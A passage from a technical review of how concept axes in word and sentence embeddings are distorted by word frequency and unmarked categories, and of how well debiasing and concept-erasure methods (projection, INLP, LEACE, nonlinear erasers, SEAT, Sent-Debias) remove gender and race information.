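Reward models, which developers use to train language models toward answers people prefer, show a partial parallel to van Loon and colleagues' result. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten of them on one-word answers. When the prompt asked for the best thing, all ten gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words, but only two still did after a control for sentiment. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, seven did so before the control and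 eight after it. The positivity of common words thus explains most of the first result and none of the second. None of these studies repeats the shuffling test on hidden states, so the size of the effect on a typical axis in a language model remains uncertain.

### When one pole is the default

Poles can also be unequal for cultural reasons. English speakers who write "novelist" and "Black novelist" but rarely "white novelist" treat white as the default, which sociologists call the unmarked category. In *Whose Centre Holds?* (June 2026), Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus tested whether the unmarked pole of a race axis lies closer to the centre of the embedding. If it does, ordinary words should fall on its side of the axis.

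They built axes from Sub-Saharan African and European names, which had worked well in *Anchoring race*, and scored 180 everyday words. ChatGPT suggested the candidate words, and five raters judged how strongly each one was associated with race. The raters agreed no more than chance would predict, though this may only mean that nearly all the words were neutral.

| Embedding | Position of neutral words (negative = European side) |
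|---|---|
| Wiki-News (fastText, Wikipedia and other web text) | −0.24 to −0.31, at least 99% of words on the European side |
| South African news (word2vec) | Mostly −0.03 to −0.04, about zero with Nigerian names |
| Google News (word2vec) | About −0.04 with all names combined |

The lean kept its direction in all 1,000 random subsets of the names. It was strongest in Wiki-News, the broadest of the three collections, where Ohamadike and colleagues had expected it to be weakest.

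They conclude that frequency explains only a small part of the lean, since it accounted for less than 17% of the variation in the neutral words' scores. That is convincing for Wiki-News, where the lean persisted when they switched to 189 rare words. But with the rare words, the lean almost vanished in South African news, and in Google News it moved modestly to the African side for most sets of names. European names may also be central in Wiki-News only because they are familiar to English-language writers. An axis between common and unfamiliar European names would help separate familiarity from race.

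The study also found that axis scores tend to follow one pole more than the other, which the authors call overshoot. In Google News, the scores mostly followed closeness to the African names, and in South African news, closeness to the European ones. Much of this happens because an axis score is essentially closeness to one pole minus closeness to the other, so it depends more on whichever closeness varies more. If the two are unrelated and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, it accounts for 80% of the variance in the score. An axis named after two groups can therefore mostly measure association with one of them.

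### A neutral word away from zero

A small example shows how a pole near the mean vector shifts the scores. Let the first coordinate be a component that all words share to some degree, the second the concept, and the third everything else. The mean vector is $\mu = (0.8, 0, 0)$. The marked pole is $A = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the unmarked pole is $B = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$. Both have length 1, and $B$ is closer to the mean. The axis is

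$$a = A - B = (-0.2,\; 1.4,\; 0)$$

"Table", at (0.8, 0, 0.6), has no concept component, yet its dot product with the axis is −0.16, which puts it on the unmarked side. "Lamp", at (0.6, 0, 0.8), also has no concept component, but it scores −0.12 because it has less of the shared component.

Subtracting the mean from every word moves "table" to 0 and "lamp" to 0.04. The gap between them stays the same, because

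$$(w - \mu)\cdot a = w \cdot a - \mu \cdot a$$

and $\mu \cdot a$ is the same for every word. The axis doesn't change either, since the mean cancels when one pole is subtracted from the other. For plain projections, subtracting the mean can therefore only move the zero point, though with cosines it can also change the ranking. Removing the first coordinate altogether gives both words a score of zero.

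### Corrections and what they cost

Mean subtraction is the mildest correction, but it requires choosing a mean. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that the usual average gives "the", which makes up about 6% of English text, the same weight as "isotropy", which is about a million times rarer. This average mostly reflects rare words, and weighting by frequency gives a different centre. On a test of sentence similarity, GloVe scored 46.2 before correction, 45.2 after subtracting the plain mean and 52.3 after subtracting the weighted mean. The weighted mean seems better for that task, but such a test cannot establish which words are neutral.

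Mu and Viswanath subtract the mean and then also remove the top few principal components, roughly three for a 300-dimensional embedding. This raised agreement with human judgments of word similarity by about 2%, but analogy accuracy by only 0.4%, probably because analogies already subtract one word's vector from another's, which cancels much of what the two share. But a dominant component can carry meaning. The first components that Karkada and colleagues found in word2vec corresponded to people's names, government and geography, and an analyst who uses names to measure race would not want to remove the names component.

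Standardising the dimensions keeps all of them but equalises their influence. The simplest version rescales each coordinate, which helped Lucy and colleagues with BERT, where a few coordinates can dominate the cosine. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, applied this to ten WEAT tests in seven models. Before whitening, the average cosine between random vectors was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2. Newer models still vary widely, with averages from 0.26 to 0.85 in the text-embedding models that *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) examined.

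With whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of white and Black names, as one would expect if rare names had inflated the original scores, but Ono and colleagues didn't test that explanation. In GPT-2, the score for the association of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones went from −0.87 to 1.05. This is good evidence that the original score was wrong, because people show that association very reliably.

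However, a high average cosine is a poor predictor of which results will change. RoBERTa had an average cosine of 0.95, but only one of its ten results changed in significance, compared with three for word2vec. This is presumably because WEAT subtracts cosines, which cancels any constant they all share. Whitening also has drawbacks. It amplifies directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise, and the result depends on the text used to estimate $\Sigma$. It slightly lowered performance on sentence similarity in four of the seven models. Bernas and colleagues add that uneven spread may partly reflect useful structure, in which case making the space uniform discards information.

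An analyst can address the problem before training or scoring by choosing seed words so that both poles have similar average frequencies. The words don't have to be matched in pairs if the axis is a difference of averages. Valentini and colleagues recommend either this or duplicating documents until the seeds are balanced, but they note that balancing many words at once is hard. Matching frequencies also restricts the choice of seeds, and dropping "she" and "he" because of their frequencies could change which aspect of gender the axis measures.

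### Are rankings safer than zero points?

Rankings fail when the error differs from word to word, as it did in GloVe, where frequent and rare words moved in opposite directions. They are safer in cases like FastText, where the error was roughly the same for every word when "he" became rarer. Rankings are therefore most trustworthy among words of similar frequency. For a mixed list, an analyst can check whether the scores correlate with log frequency and, if so, control for it.

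Frequency can distort comparisons of the same words across different texts, because the seed words' frequencies can change even if those of the compared words don't. This was the problem with van Loon and colleagues' comparison of cities, and it could also affect a comparison between decades if "she" became more common relative to "he".

A study that needs a zero point can take it from a comparison instead of the geometry. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how far a model's associations have shifted from those of a reference model. This comparison cancels distortions that the two models share, but also any bias they share. For a single embedding, an analyst can score ungendered words about as frequent as "nurse" and report how far the score for "nurse" lies from their average.

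## Whether a concept is confined to its axis

If all of an embedding's information about gender lay on the gender direction, deleting that direction would delete the information. Researchers can test this using debiasing by projection, a method first developed to make software fairer. They delete the axis and check whether a program can still sort the altered vectors into feminine and masculine. It usually can, but it is harder to tell whether the program is detecting gender itself or topics associated with it, such as sport and fashion.

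### Neutralise and equalise

Bolukbasi and colleagues debias an embedding in two steps. The first, neutralising, applies to every word that isn't gendered by definition. It subtracts the word's component along the gender direction $g$ and scales what is left back to length 1. The second, equalising, applies to pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. It makes the two vectors identical except for gender and puts them at equal distances on either side of zero. If $\nu$ is the average of the pair without its gender component, the new vectors are

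$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g$$

Let $g$ be (1, 0, 0), with positive values feminine. "Grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (−0.8, 0, 0.6) and "babysit" is (0.28, 0.96, 0), all of length 1. "Babysit" has a cosine of 0.94 with "grandmother" and −0.22 with "grandfather". Neutralising moves it to (0, 1, 0), where the cosines are 0.8 and 0. It is still much closer to "grandmother" because the two grandparent words also differ in the other coordinates. Equalising replaces those coordinates with their average, (0.4, 0.3), and moves the two words to (0.87, 0.4, 0.3) and (−0.87, 0.4, 0.3). "Babysit" now has a cosine of 0.4 with both. But equalising also deletes legitimate differences, such as the legal sense that only "grandfather" has.

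This worked well by the measures Bolukbasi and colleagues used. The share of generated analogies that most crowdworkers judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%, and the embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies barely changed.

They were also aware of what they called indirect bias, an association between two neutral words that comes from gender. "Receptionist", for example, is closer to "softball" than to "football". To measure gender's contribution to the similarity of two words $w$ and $v$, they compared the cosine before and after removing the gender components:

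$$\beta(w,v) = \frac{w \cdot v - \cos(w_\perp, v_\perp)}{w \cdot v}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is $w$ without its gender component. $\beta$ was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", but only 2% for "footballer" and "football". However, $\beta$ measures only gender that lies on the axis, so it is zero by construction for any two neutralised words, even if their vectors still encode gender elsewhere.

### Gender without the gender direction

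Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender in the rest of the space. They started from the observation that most words stay about as similar to one another as they were before. The dot product of two words splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot v = (w \cdot g)(v \cdot g) + w_\perp \cdot v_\perp$$

Deleting the axis removes only the product of two words' projections from their dot product. That product is 0.09 for two words with projections of 0.3, and less than 0.01 for two occupations with the average projection of 0.08. After the deletion, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

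Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiased embeddings: the Google News embedding after neutralising and equalising, and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues that pushes gender into the last coordinate during training so that a user can drop it. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and took the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine of the rest, ranked by projection on he minus she before debiasing. They first clustered these 1,000 words into two groups without using the labels. They then trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. Finally, they counted the masculine words among each profession's nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the profession's original gender score.

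| Test | Google News, before → after | GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Non-linear classifier | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation with masculine neighbours | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

After debiasing, WEAT still found significant associations between male and female names and three contrasts: career versus family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They argue that debiasing methods that target this direction mostly hide the bias.

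The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but part of the result would hold for almost any axis. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the word vectors and $g$ the deleted direction. The share of the variance in the deleted scores that a linear regression can predict from the remaining coordinates is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{(g^\top \Sigma\, g)(g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g)}$$

After the gender axis $g$ is deleted, the rest of the embedding predicts none of the variance in words' scores along $g$ only if those scores are uncorrelated with everything perpendicular to $g$. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for gender and one for sport, and they correlate at 0.8 across words. Deleting the gender coordinate leaves the sport coordinate, which predicts 64% of the variance in the deleted scores. Attributes correlate throughout real embeddings, so an arbitrary axis, such as the one from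 "eurozone" to "danced", might also leave recoverable traces. Gonen and Goldberg don't report a comparison with such an axis, so their results show that much of the ordering along the gender axis is recoverable without it, but not that gender is unusual in this respect.

### A proof that projection works

In the same year, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection does remove bias, under their definition of it. They call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to a pair $(x, y)$ if $M_{w,x} = M_{w,y}$, where $M$ is the co-occurrence table that the embedding factorises. For example, "door" is unbiased with respect to male–female if its entries for the two words are equal. Their Debiasing Theorem states that if we subtract from $w$ its projection on the subspace spanned by the differences $x - y$ for a set of pairs, then $w$ is unbiased in the table rebuilt from the new vectors, with respect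 to every pair in the set.

The proof is short. After the subtraction, the new vector $w'$ is perpendicular to every difference, so $w' \cdot (x - y) = 0$. If each context vector is a scaled copy of the word vector, $x_c = \lambda x$, then

$$w' \cdot x_c - w' \cdot y_c = \lambda\, w' \cdot (x - y) = 0$$

and these dot products are the entries of the table. Most of the work is done by the assumptions that the factorisation is exact and that context vectors are scaled copies.

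The theorem also doesn't cover the usual procedure. It requires removing the full span of the differences from vectors with their original lengths, but Bolukbasi and colleagues first scale all vectors to length 1 and then remove only one principal component.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge as the main limit that debiasing "nurse" with the pair man–woman does not guarantee that it is also unbiased with respect to policeman–policewoman, because the difference between those two vectors may point in another direction. They suggest that this is why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words after debiasing with a handful of pairs.

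The two results are compatible because they concern different entries of the table. The theorem makes the entries for "nurse" with "she" and "nurse" with "he" equal. Gonen and Goldberg's clusters depend on entries such as "nurse" with "receptionist", which projection barely changes. For the same reason, missing pairs are probably only part of the explanation. Even a complete list of gendered pairs would guarantee only that each neutral word is equally close to both words of each pair, so neutral words could still resemble one another.

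*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) gives an example of how such resemblances arise. Suppose writers call engineers handsome three times as often when the engineer is a man, and two thirds of the engineers they mention are men. If they mentioned men and women equally often, "handsome" would appear with "engineer" 6/7 as often. The extra seventh comes from gender. It persists in sentences with no pronoun, and making "engineer" equally close to "he" and "she" doesn't remove it.

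### Removing more components

One component may be too few. Kresin and colleagues took the principal components of the differences between words in gendered pairs and removed increasing numbers of them from word2vec, GloVe and FastText embeddings. The first component held 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten more than 93%. Removing the first component reduced DirectBias to almost zero in all three embeddings, and removing more made little further difference.

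WEAT scores, by contrast, fell slowly and irregularly as more components were removed, and removing any single component hardly changed them. Words also lost more and more of their original nearest neighbours. Kresin and colleagues conclude that direct bias is concentrated in one direction while associative bias is spread across many, and that removing more of the associative bias damages the embedding.

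The first of these findings is nearly true by definition. If the gender direction is the first component, deleting that component makes every projection on it zero, whatever the embedding contains. The average distance that words move, which they also measure, can only grow as more components are deleted. The WEAT and neighbour results are more informative, though the loss of neighbours would have been easier to interpret if they had compared it with the loss from removing random directions.

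Vargas and Cotterell also found that the same projection can affect WEAT scores very differently. In the Google News embedding, removing the gender subspace lowered the effect size for career and family from 1.62 to 1.33, but reversed the effect for mathematics and the arts, from 1.00 to −0.54. A score that moves past zero is an overcorrection, so it can't count as successful removal either.

### Directions learned from data

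All of these components came from word pairs that people chose. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*, which learns the directions instead. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects every vector onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's axis, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing. They then call the concept linearly guarded.

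"Null It Out" repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender from word vectors, then removes the direction the classifier used. It applied 35 rounds of this to GloVe, using the 7,500 most masculine words, the 7,500 most feminine and 7,500 neutral ones. Afterward, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling masculine from feminine words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Clusters of the most gendered words had matched gender perfectly but no longer matched it at all, and the three WEAT bias tests that use names no longer gave significant results. Agreement with human judgments of word similarity improved from 0.373 to 0.489 on one standard test.

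Learned directions also did better than the same number of chosen ones. Removing ten learned directions left a linear classifier with 54.4% accuracy, while removing the differences of the ten standard gender pairs left it with 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues take this as evidence that text marks gender in many subtle ways that people wouldn't think of, and that the gender subspace spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

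However, the number of directions INLP removes is a poor guide to how many dimensions gender occupies. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a concept is linearly guarded, meaning no linear predictor can do better than giving everyone the same answer, if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If the groups share an average, the predictor therefore can't beat a constant answer under any convex loss, a broad class that includes the usual losses for training classifiers. If the averages differ, some linear predictor can exploit the difference. For a concept with two groups, equalising the averages requires removing only one direction.

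The earlier example with two noisy groups, whose averages differ by (1, 1), shows why INLP needs more than one round. The first round removes the classifier's axis, roughly (0.01, 1). This leaves almost exactly the noisy first coordinate, where the averages still differ by 1, so a new classifier gets about 60% right. A second round removes that coordinate, leaving nothing of the two-dimensional space. Projecting out the difference of the averages, (1, 1), guards the concept in one step.

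Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared the two approaches on the gender experiments. One projection along the difference of averages removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP gave better WEAT scores, however.

LEACE goes further and finds the smallest change that equalises the averages. With $\delta$ for the difference between two groups' averages, $\mu$ for the overall average and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of all the vectors, its formula reduces to

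$$r(x) = x - \frac{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta) \cdot (x - \mu)}{\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\; \delta$$

The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the classifier's axis from linear discriminant analysis. LEACE therefore scores each vector on the classifier's axis and subtracts that score along the difference of averages, combining two of the standard methods for finding an axis. In the example, ordinary projection along (1, 1) would discard half of the variation within the groups, while LEACE discards very little.

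Belrose and colleagues used INLP and LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing.

These results also explain why even linear classifiers can still separate masculine-leaning from feminine-leaning words after he minus she is deleted. The difference between the two groups' averages, taken over thousands of words, contains everything that distinguishes the groups, including sport and fashion, and he minus she is only partly aligned with that difference.

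### Erasure against non-linear predictors

Two groups with the same average can still be easy to tell apart. If feminine words are at −1 and 1 on some coordinate and masculine words are at 0, both averages are zero, but a rule based on distance from zero separates them perfectly. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different non-linear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that a concept is gone.

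Vargas and Cotterell asked whether the gender subspace is curved. They replaced PCA with kernel PCA, which finds components after implicitly transforming the vectors non-linearly. They removed the gender component in the transformed space, then repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classification test on word2vec and GloVe.

| Removal | Word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Linear | 70.2% | 75.7% |
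| Radial kernel | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Laplace kernel | 72.0% | 91.4% |

None of the kernels was clearly better than the linear method, and Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures much of gender bias. The evidence for this is fairly weak. A classifier is still right 70% of the time, so both versions leave a lot behind, and their similar scores could also mean that they fail in the same way. Vargas and Cotterell acknowledge that another non-linear method might do better. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) sets their approach aside because it extends a linear method that was itself in doubt.

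Later methods target non-linear predictors directly. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the whole distribution of vectors between groups instead of just the averages, but they still call the general problem largely open. Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much useful information is lost as erasure becomes more complete. The trade-off was better in more capable language models, whose representations keep different attributes more separate. This mildly supports the hope that concepts have their own place in newer models.

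*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers the strongest guarantee so far. The method trains one network to turn a language model's vector $x$ into an erased version $z$, and a second to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the concept label $c$. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any statistical dependence between $z$ and $c$. If $z$ is fully independent of $c$, no predictor can recover the concept from it. If the rebuilt vectors are also perfect, $z$ has kept everything except the concept, because the label was the only other input. On BERT representations of biographies, the method hid gender while preserving information about profession better than competing methods did.

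| Method | What it achieves | Predictors it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralise and equalise | Neutral words are equally close to both words of an equalised pair | None in general |
| INLP | Newly trained linear classifiers do no better than guessing | Linear ones, as far as training can find them |
| LEACE | All groups have the same average | All linear ones under convex losses, on the data used to fit it |
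| Simai and colleagues' networks | The vector is independent of the concept | All, if training reaches exact independence |

Real training only approximates the last condition. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, no practical method can prevent every non-linear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying other information, since a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form.

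The proof by Simai and colleagues also assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else worth keeping. They point out that without this independence, no eraser can remove the concept perfectly and preserve the rest perfectly, although small departures from independence did little harm in their simulations. An embedding that associates gender with sport, clothing and occupations doesn't meet this assumption.

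### Gender or topic?

Debiasing is supposed to remove gender that comes from stereotype, as in "receptionist", and keep gender that comes from definition, as in "waitress", so its success depends on sorting the words correctly.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 gendered words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the longer list included "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but left out "godfather". They proposed computing one direction from definitional pairs such as man–woman and another from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife, then neutralising only words that project more strongly on the second.

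Among strongly gendered analogies, this preserved 94.9% of the appropriate ones and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. With the extended list, the same projection preserved 16.5% of the appropriate ones and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones, nearly the reverse of the goal. So definitional and stereotypical gender lie along at least somewhat different directions.

The residual clusters are also hard to interpret, because the tests label words by their original position on he minus she. The most masculine words in Gonen and Goldberg's test included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most feminine included "bra" and "breastfeeding". A program that separates these lists could be separating sport from clothing and motherhood. A reasonable debiasing method should keep the sports words together, because they are related in meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the same point about "mathematician" and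 "geometry", which both lean masculine but would be similar anyway.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that, after INLP, a profession's number of originally masculine neighbours still correlated at 0.734 with its original gender score, down from 0.852. They caution that "chemist" may have masculine neighbours simply because the other sciences were originally masculine too. George and colleagues think clustering tests lack a clear target because nobody knows how dispersed stereotyped words should be.

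Gonen and Goldberg have a good answer when the concern is discrimination. A program that screens job applications can learn to favour men from words associated with being a man, even if the applications contain no pronouns, so it doesn't matter for that purpose whether the words cluster because of gender or because of sport. The distinction matters a great deal for finding where an embedding represents gender, since a cluster of sports words is not a second copy of the gender axis.

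Recent work on image embeddings explains why no eraser can fully satisfy both concerns. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a concept that is associated with a legitimate task. Applied to words, the concept could be gender and the task could be telling sport from other topics. Suppose 80% of masculine-leaning words are about sport but only 20% of feminine-leaning ones are. Suppose also that, within each topic, the masculine and feminine words have the same average, so that an analyst who knows the topic learns nothing more about gender from a linear classifier. If the averages of the two topics differ by a vector $d$, the averages of the two genders then differ by

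$$(0.8 - 0.2)\, d = 0.6\, d$$

Gender is linearly guarded across the whole vocabulary only if this is zero. That requires $d = 0$, which makes the topics linearly indistinguishable. Any eraser that equalises the overall averages but keeps the topics linearly distinguishable must therefore create or leave a gender difference within at least one topic. He and colleagues prove this for any two associated labels, and found such within-group differences after LEACE in all four general-purpose image models they tested.

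Belrose and colleagues' experiment on the BERT biographies may show the same problem. Before erasure, a classifier's success at identifying people's professions differed between women and men by an average of 0.198 across professions. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced the gap to 0.084 and lowered overall accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Gender was linearly guarded across all the biographies, but this didn't ensure that it was guarded among nurses or among surgeons.

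An alternative from He and colleagues equalises the averages within each task group and leaves the overall difference alone. They tested it on hospital X-rays, where the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost under LEACE, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis.

The same idea would make a better test of word embeddings. An analyst could delete the gender direction, train a classifier on some topics, and check whether it still separates feminine from masculine words within a single new topic, such as "softball" from "football". Success would be hard to attribute to topic. The clustering tests combine all topics, so they can't distinguish gender information that remains outside the axis from the subjects that writers associate with women and men.

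## Whether axes carry over from words to sentences

Subject matter complicates axes for sentences even more than axes for words, because every sentence has a topic, a tone and an intended reader besides the property an analyst wants to score. In the simplest case, the axis carries over automatically. If a sentence's vector is the average of its $n$ word vectors, then

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\right)\cdot a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot a$$

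so the sentence's score is the average of its words' scores. Such a score can't handle negation. "Not good" gets the average of "not" and "good", and "not bad" gets the average of "not" and "bad". If "good" scores above "bad", then "not good" has to score above "not bad".

A language model can avoid this error because its vector for each word depends on the other words. But the analyst then needs sentences or contrasting texts instead of seed words alone, and has to reduce many token vectors to one, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last. Each of these choices can change the axis.

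### Template sentences

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended WEAT to sentences by placing its words in sentence templates that add as little meaning as possible. "Katie" becomes "This is Katie." and "love" becomes "There is love." Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the WEAT formulas unchanged to the sentence vectors. They ran it on seven encoders, from plain averages of GloVe vectors to BERT and the first GPT. The table gives some of the effect sizes, with an asterisk for those significant at the 1% level after correction for multiple tests.

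| Test | Input | GloVe average | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | Words | 1.50* | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | Sentences | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| Male and female names, career and family | Words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Male and female names, career and family | Sentences | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

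The newer encoders look less biased, but they also barely associate flowers with pleasantness when given single words, which suggests that the test is failing to detect associations.

Some of the results are also inconsistent. Mathematics versus the arts and science versus the arts are nearly the same contrast, and with averaged GloVe vectors both sentence tests had a p-value of 10⁻⁵. With BERT, the p-values were 10⁻⁵ and 0.14, and with GPT they were 0.89 and 10⁻⁴. ELMo's results were odder on three tests of white and Black names, each with fewer words than the one before. The evidence should weaken as the lists shrink, but the p-values were 1, 0.97 and 10⁻⁴. Because the test is one-sided, a p-value near 1 means an association in the opposite direction, so the apparent bias reversed with the shortest list. May and colleagues conclude that SEAT can detect bias but can't show its absence, and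 that its results may not generalise beyond the words and sentences tested.

Tests on sentences gave significant results more often than tests on single words, although the effects tended to be smaller. This is probably partly because the permutation test shuffles sentences, so "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." count as separate observations even though they share a name.

May and colleagues suggest two causes for the inconsistencies: the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for these encoders. Ono and colleagues provide some evidence for the second. Instead of using templates, they averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences. Whitening raised BERT's effect for science and the arts from 0.48 to 1.15, which made it significant. In GPT-2, the effects for both mathematics and science changed from about −0.55 to between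 0.7 and 0.8, but neither was significant before or after.

SEAT is still in use, and its results depend on how the analyst computes similarity. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) ran it on an embedding model for the job market. With one vector per sentence, the model associated engineering and the arts with gender very strongly (an effect of 1.51), but showed no significant association between gender and career or family (0.34). Comparing the sentences token by token made the career and family association significant. Other audits now use realistic text. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to job titles and full job descriptions in two recent embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, and found the stereotypical associations. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) rejected SEAT for auditing hiring software because its short,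 synthetic sentences don't resemble CVs, and used real biographies instead.

### Natural sentences with one word swapped

*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents Sent-Debias, a method that takes sentences containing a seed word and copies each one with the opposite word, so "the man I love" is paired with "the woman I love". PCA on the sentence vectors then gives a gender subspace, which the method uses to debias the vectors by projection. The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken video reviews.

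Centring is a problem here too, because the published formula subtracts from each sentence the average of its own gender group. If the paired sentences have vectors $t_i + g$ and $t_i - g$, with $t_i$ for content and $g$ for gender, this leaves $t_i - \bar t$ in both groups, which removes gender and keeps only content. The pseudocode uses a different subscript, which suggests subtracting the midpoint of each pair instead. That leaves $\pm g$, as intended, so anyone who reuses the method should follow the pseudocode.

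Debiasing lowered BERT's average absolute effect over six SEAT tests from 0.354 to 0.256, compared with 0.298 when the subspace came from simple templates. But one of the six associations, between gendered terms and career and family, reversed and grew stronger, going from 0.108 to −0.437. ELMo's average hardly changed, from 0.345 to 0.333. Debiasing also lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentiment from 92.7% to 89.1%. Because SEAT can't show that bias is absent, even a score of zero would have been weak evidence that debiasing had worked.

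Liang and colleagues hypothesise that a single bias subspace exists across all possible sentences. One of their experiments is mild evidence against this. Debiasing improved when they drew the same number of sentences, 1,080, from more kinds of text. If the subspace were identical everywhere, the mix of sources wouldn't matter. A shared component plus a part specific to each kind of text would explain the result better, because mixing sources averages out the specific parts. They also had to recompute the subspace each time they fine-tuned BERT on a new task. The method remains a standard baseline, and *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies it to an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model.

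### Sentences chosen to fit the word

You often can't tell much about an adjective from a random sentence containing it. "The soup was hot" would make just as much sense with "cold". So Lucy and colleagues took up to 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and kept the 100 where the adjective's synonyms fit best compared with its antonyms. The table shows how many axes passed their test with left-out words for each combination of sentences and coordinates. With GloVe, 503 out of 723 axes passed.

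| Sentences | Original coordinates | Standardised coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 393 | 468 |
| Chosen | 436 | 512 |

Standardising the coordinates, a simple rescaling, added about 75 axes, while the more elaborate step of choosing the sentences added about 44. BERT's final lead over GloVe is small, though the left-out words also fell farther toward the correct pole on average (0.133 compared with 0.101). East–west and left–right failed in both models, and BERT also did poorly on lower-class–upper-class, a contrast that sociologists care about.

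The advantage of contextual axes is that they can score the same word differently in different sentences. To test this, Lucy and colleagues replaced the names of occupations with "person" in sentences from Wikipedia. The scores were similar for every occupation, because the word "person" affected them more than the surrounding words did. Differences emerged only when the researchers compared each occupation's sentences with typical uses of "person". Some of those differences reflected topic. For example, a sentence about a mathematician scored as highly "calculable" after the substitution.

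They then applied the axes to fourteen years of posts from misogynistic forums, replacing words for women with "person" or "people". "These people pollute our public" scored 0.240, toward "detestable", and "I have two little people and they are absolutely amazing" scored −0.156, toward "lovable". These examples are convincing but are among the most extreme of their month.

### How top-scoring sentences mislead

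Reading the sentences at the end of an axis can give a misleading idea of what it measures, because the pattern they show can change from one dataset to another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They computed BERT vectors for 624,712 sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences along single coordinates, called neurons, and along random directions. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling things out of bags and pockets.

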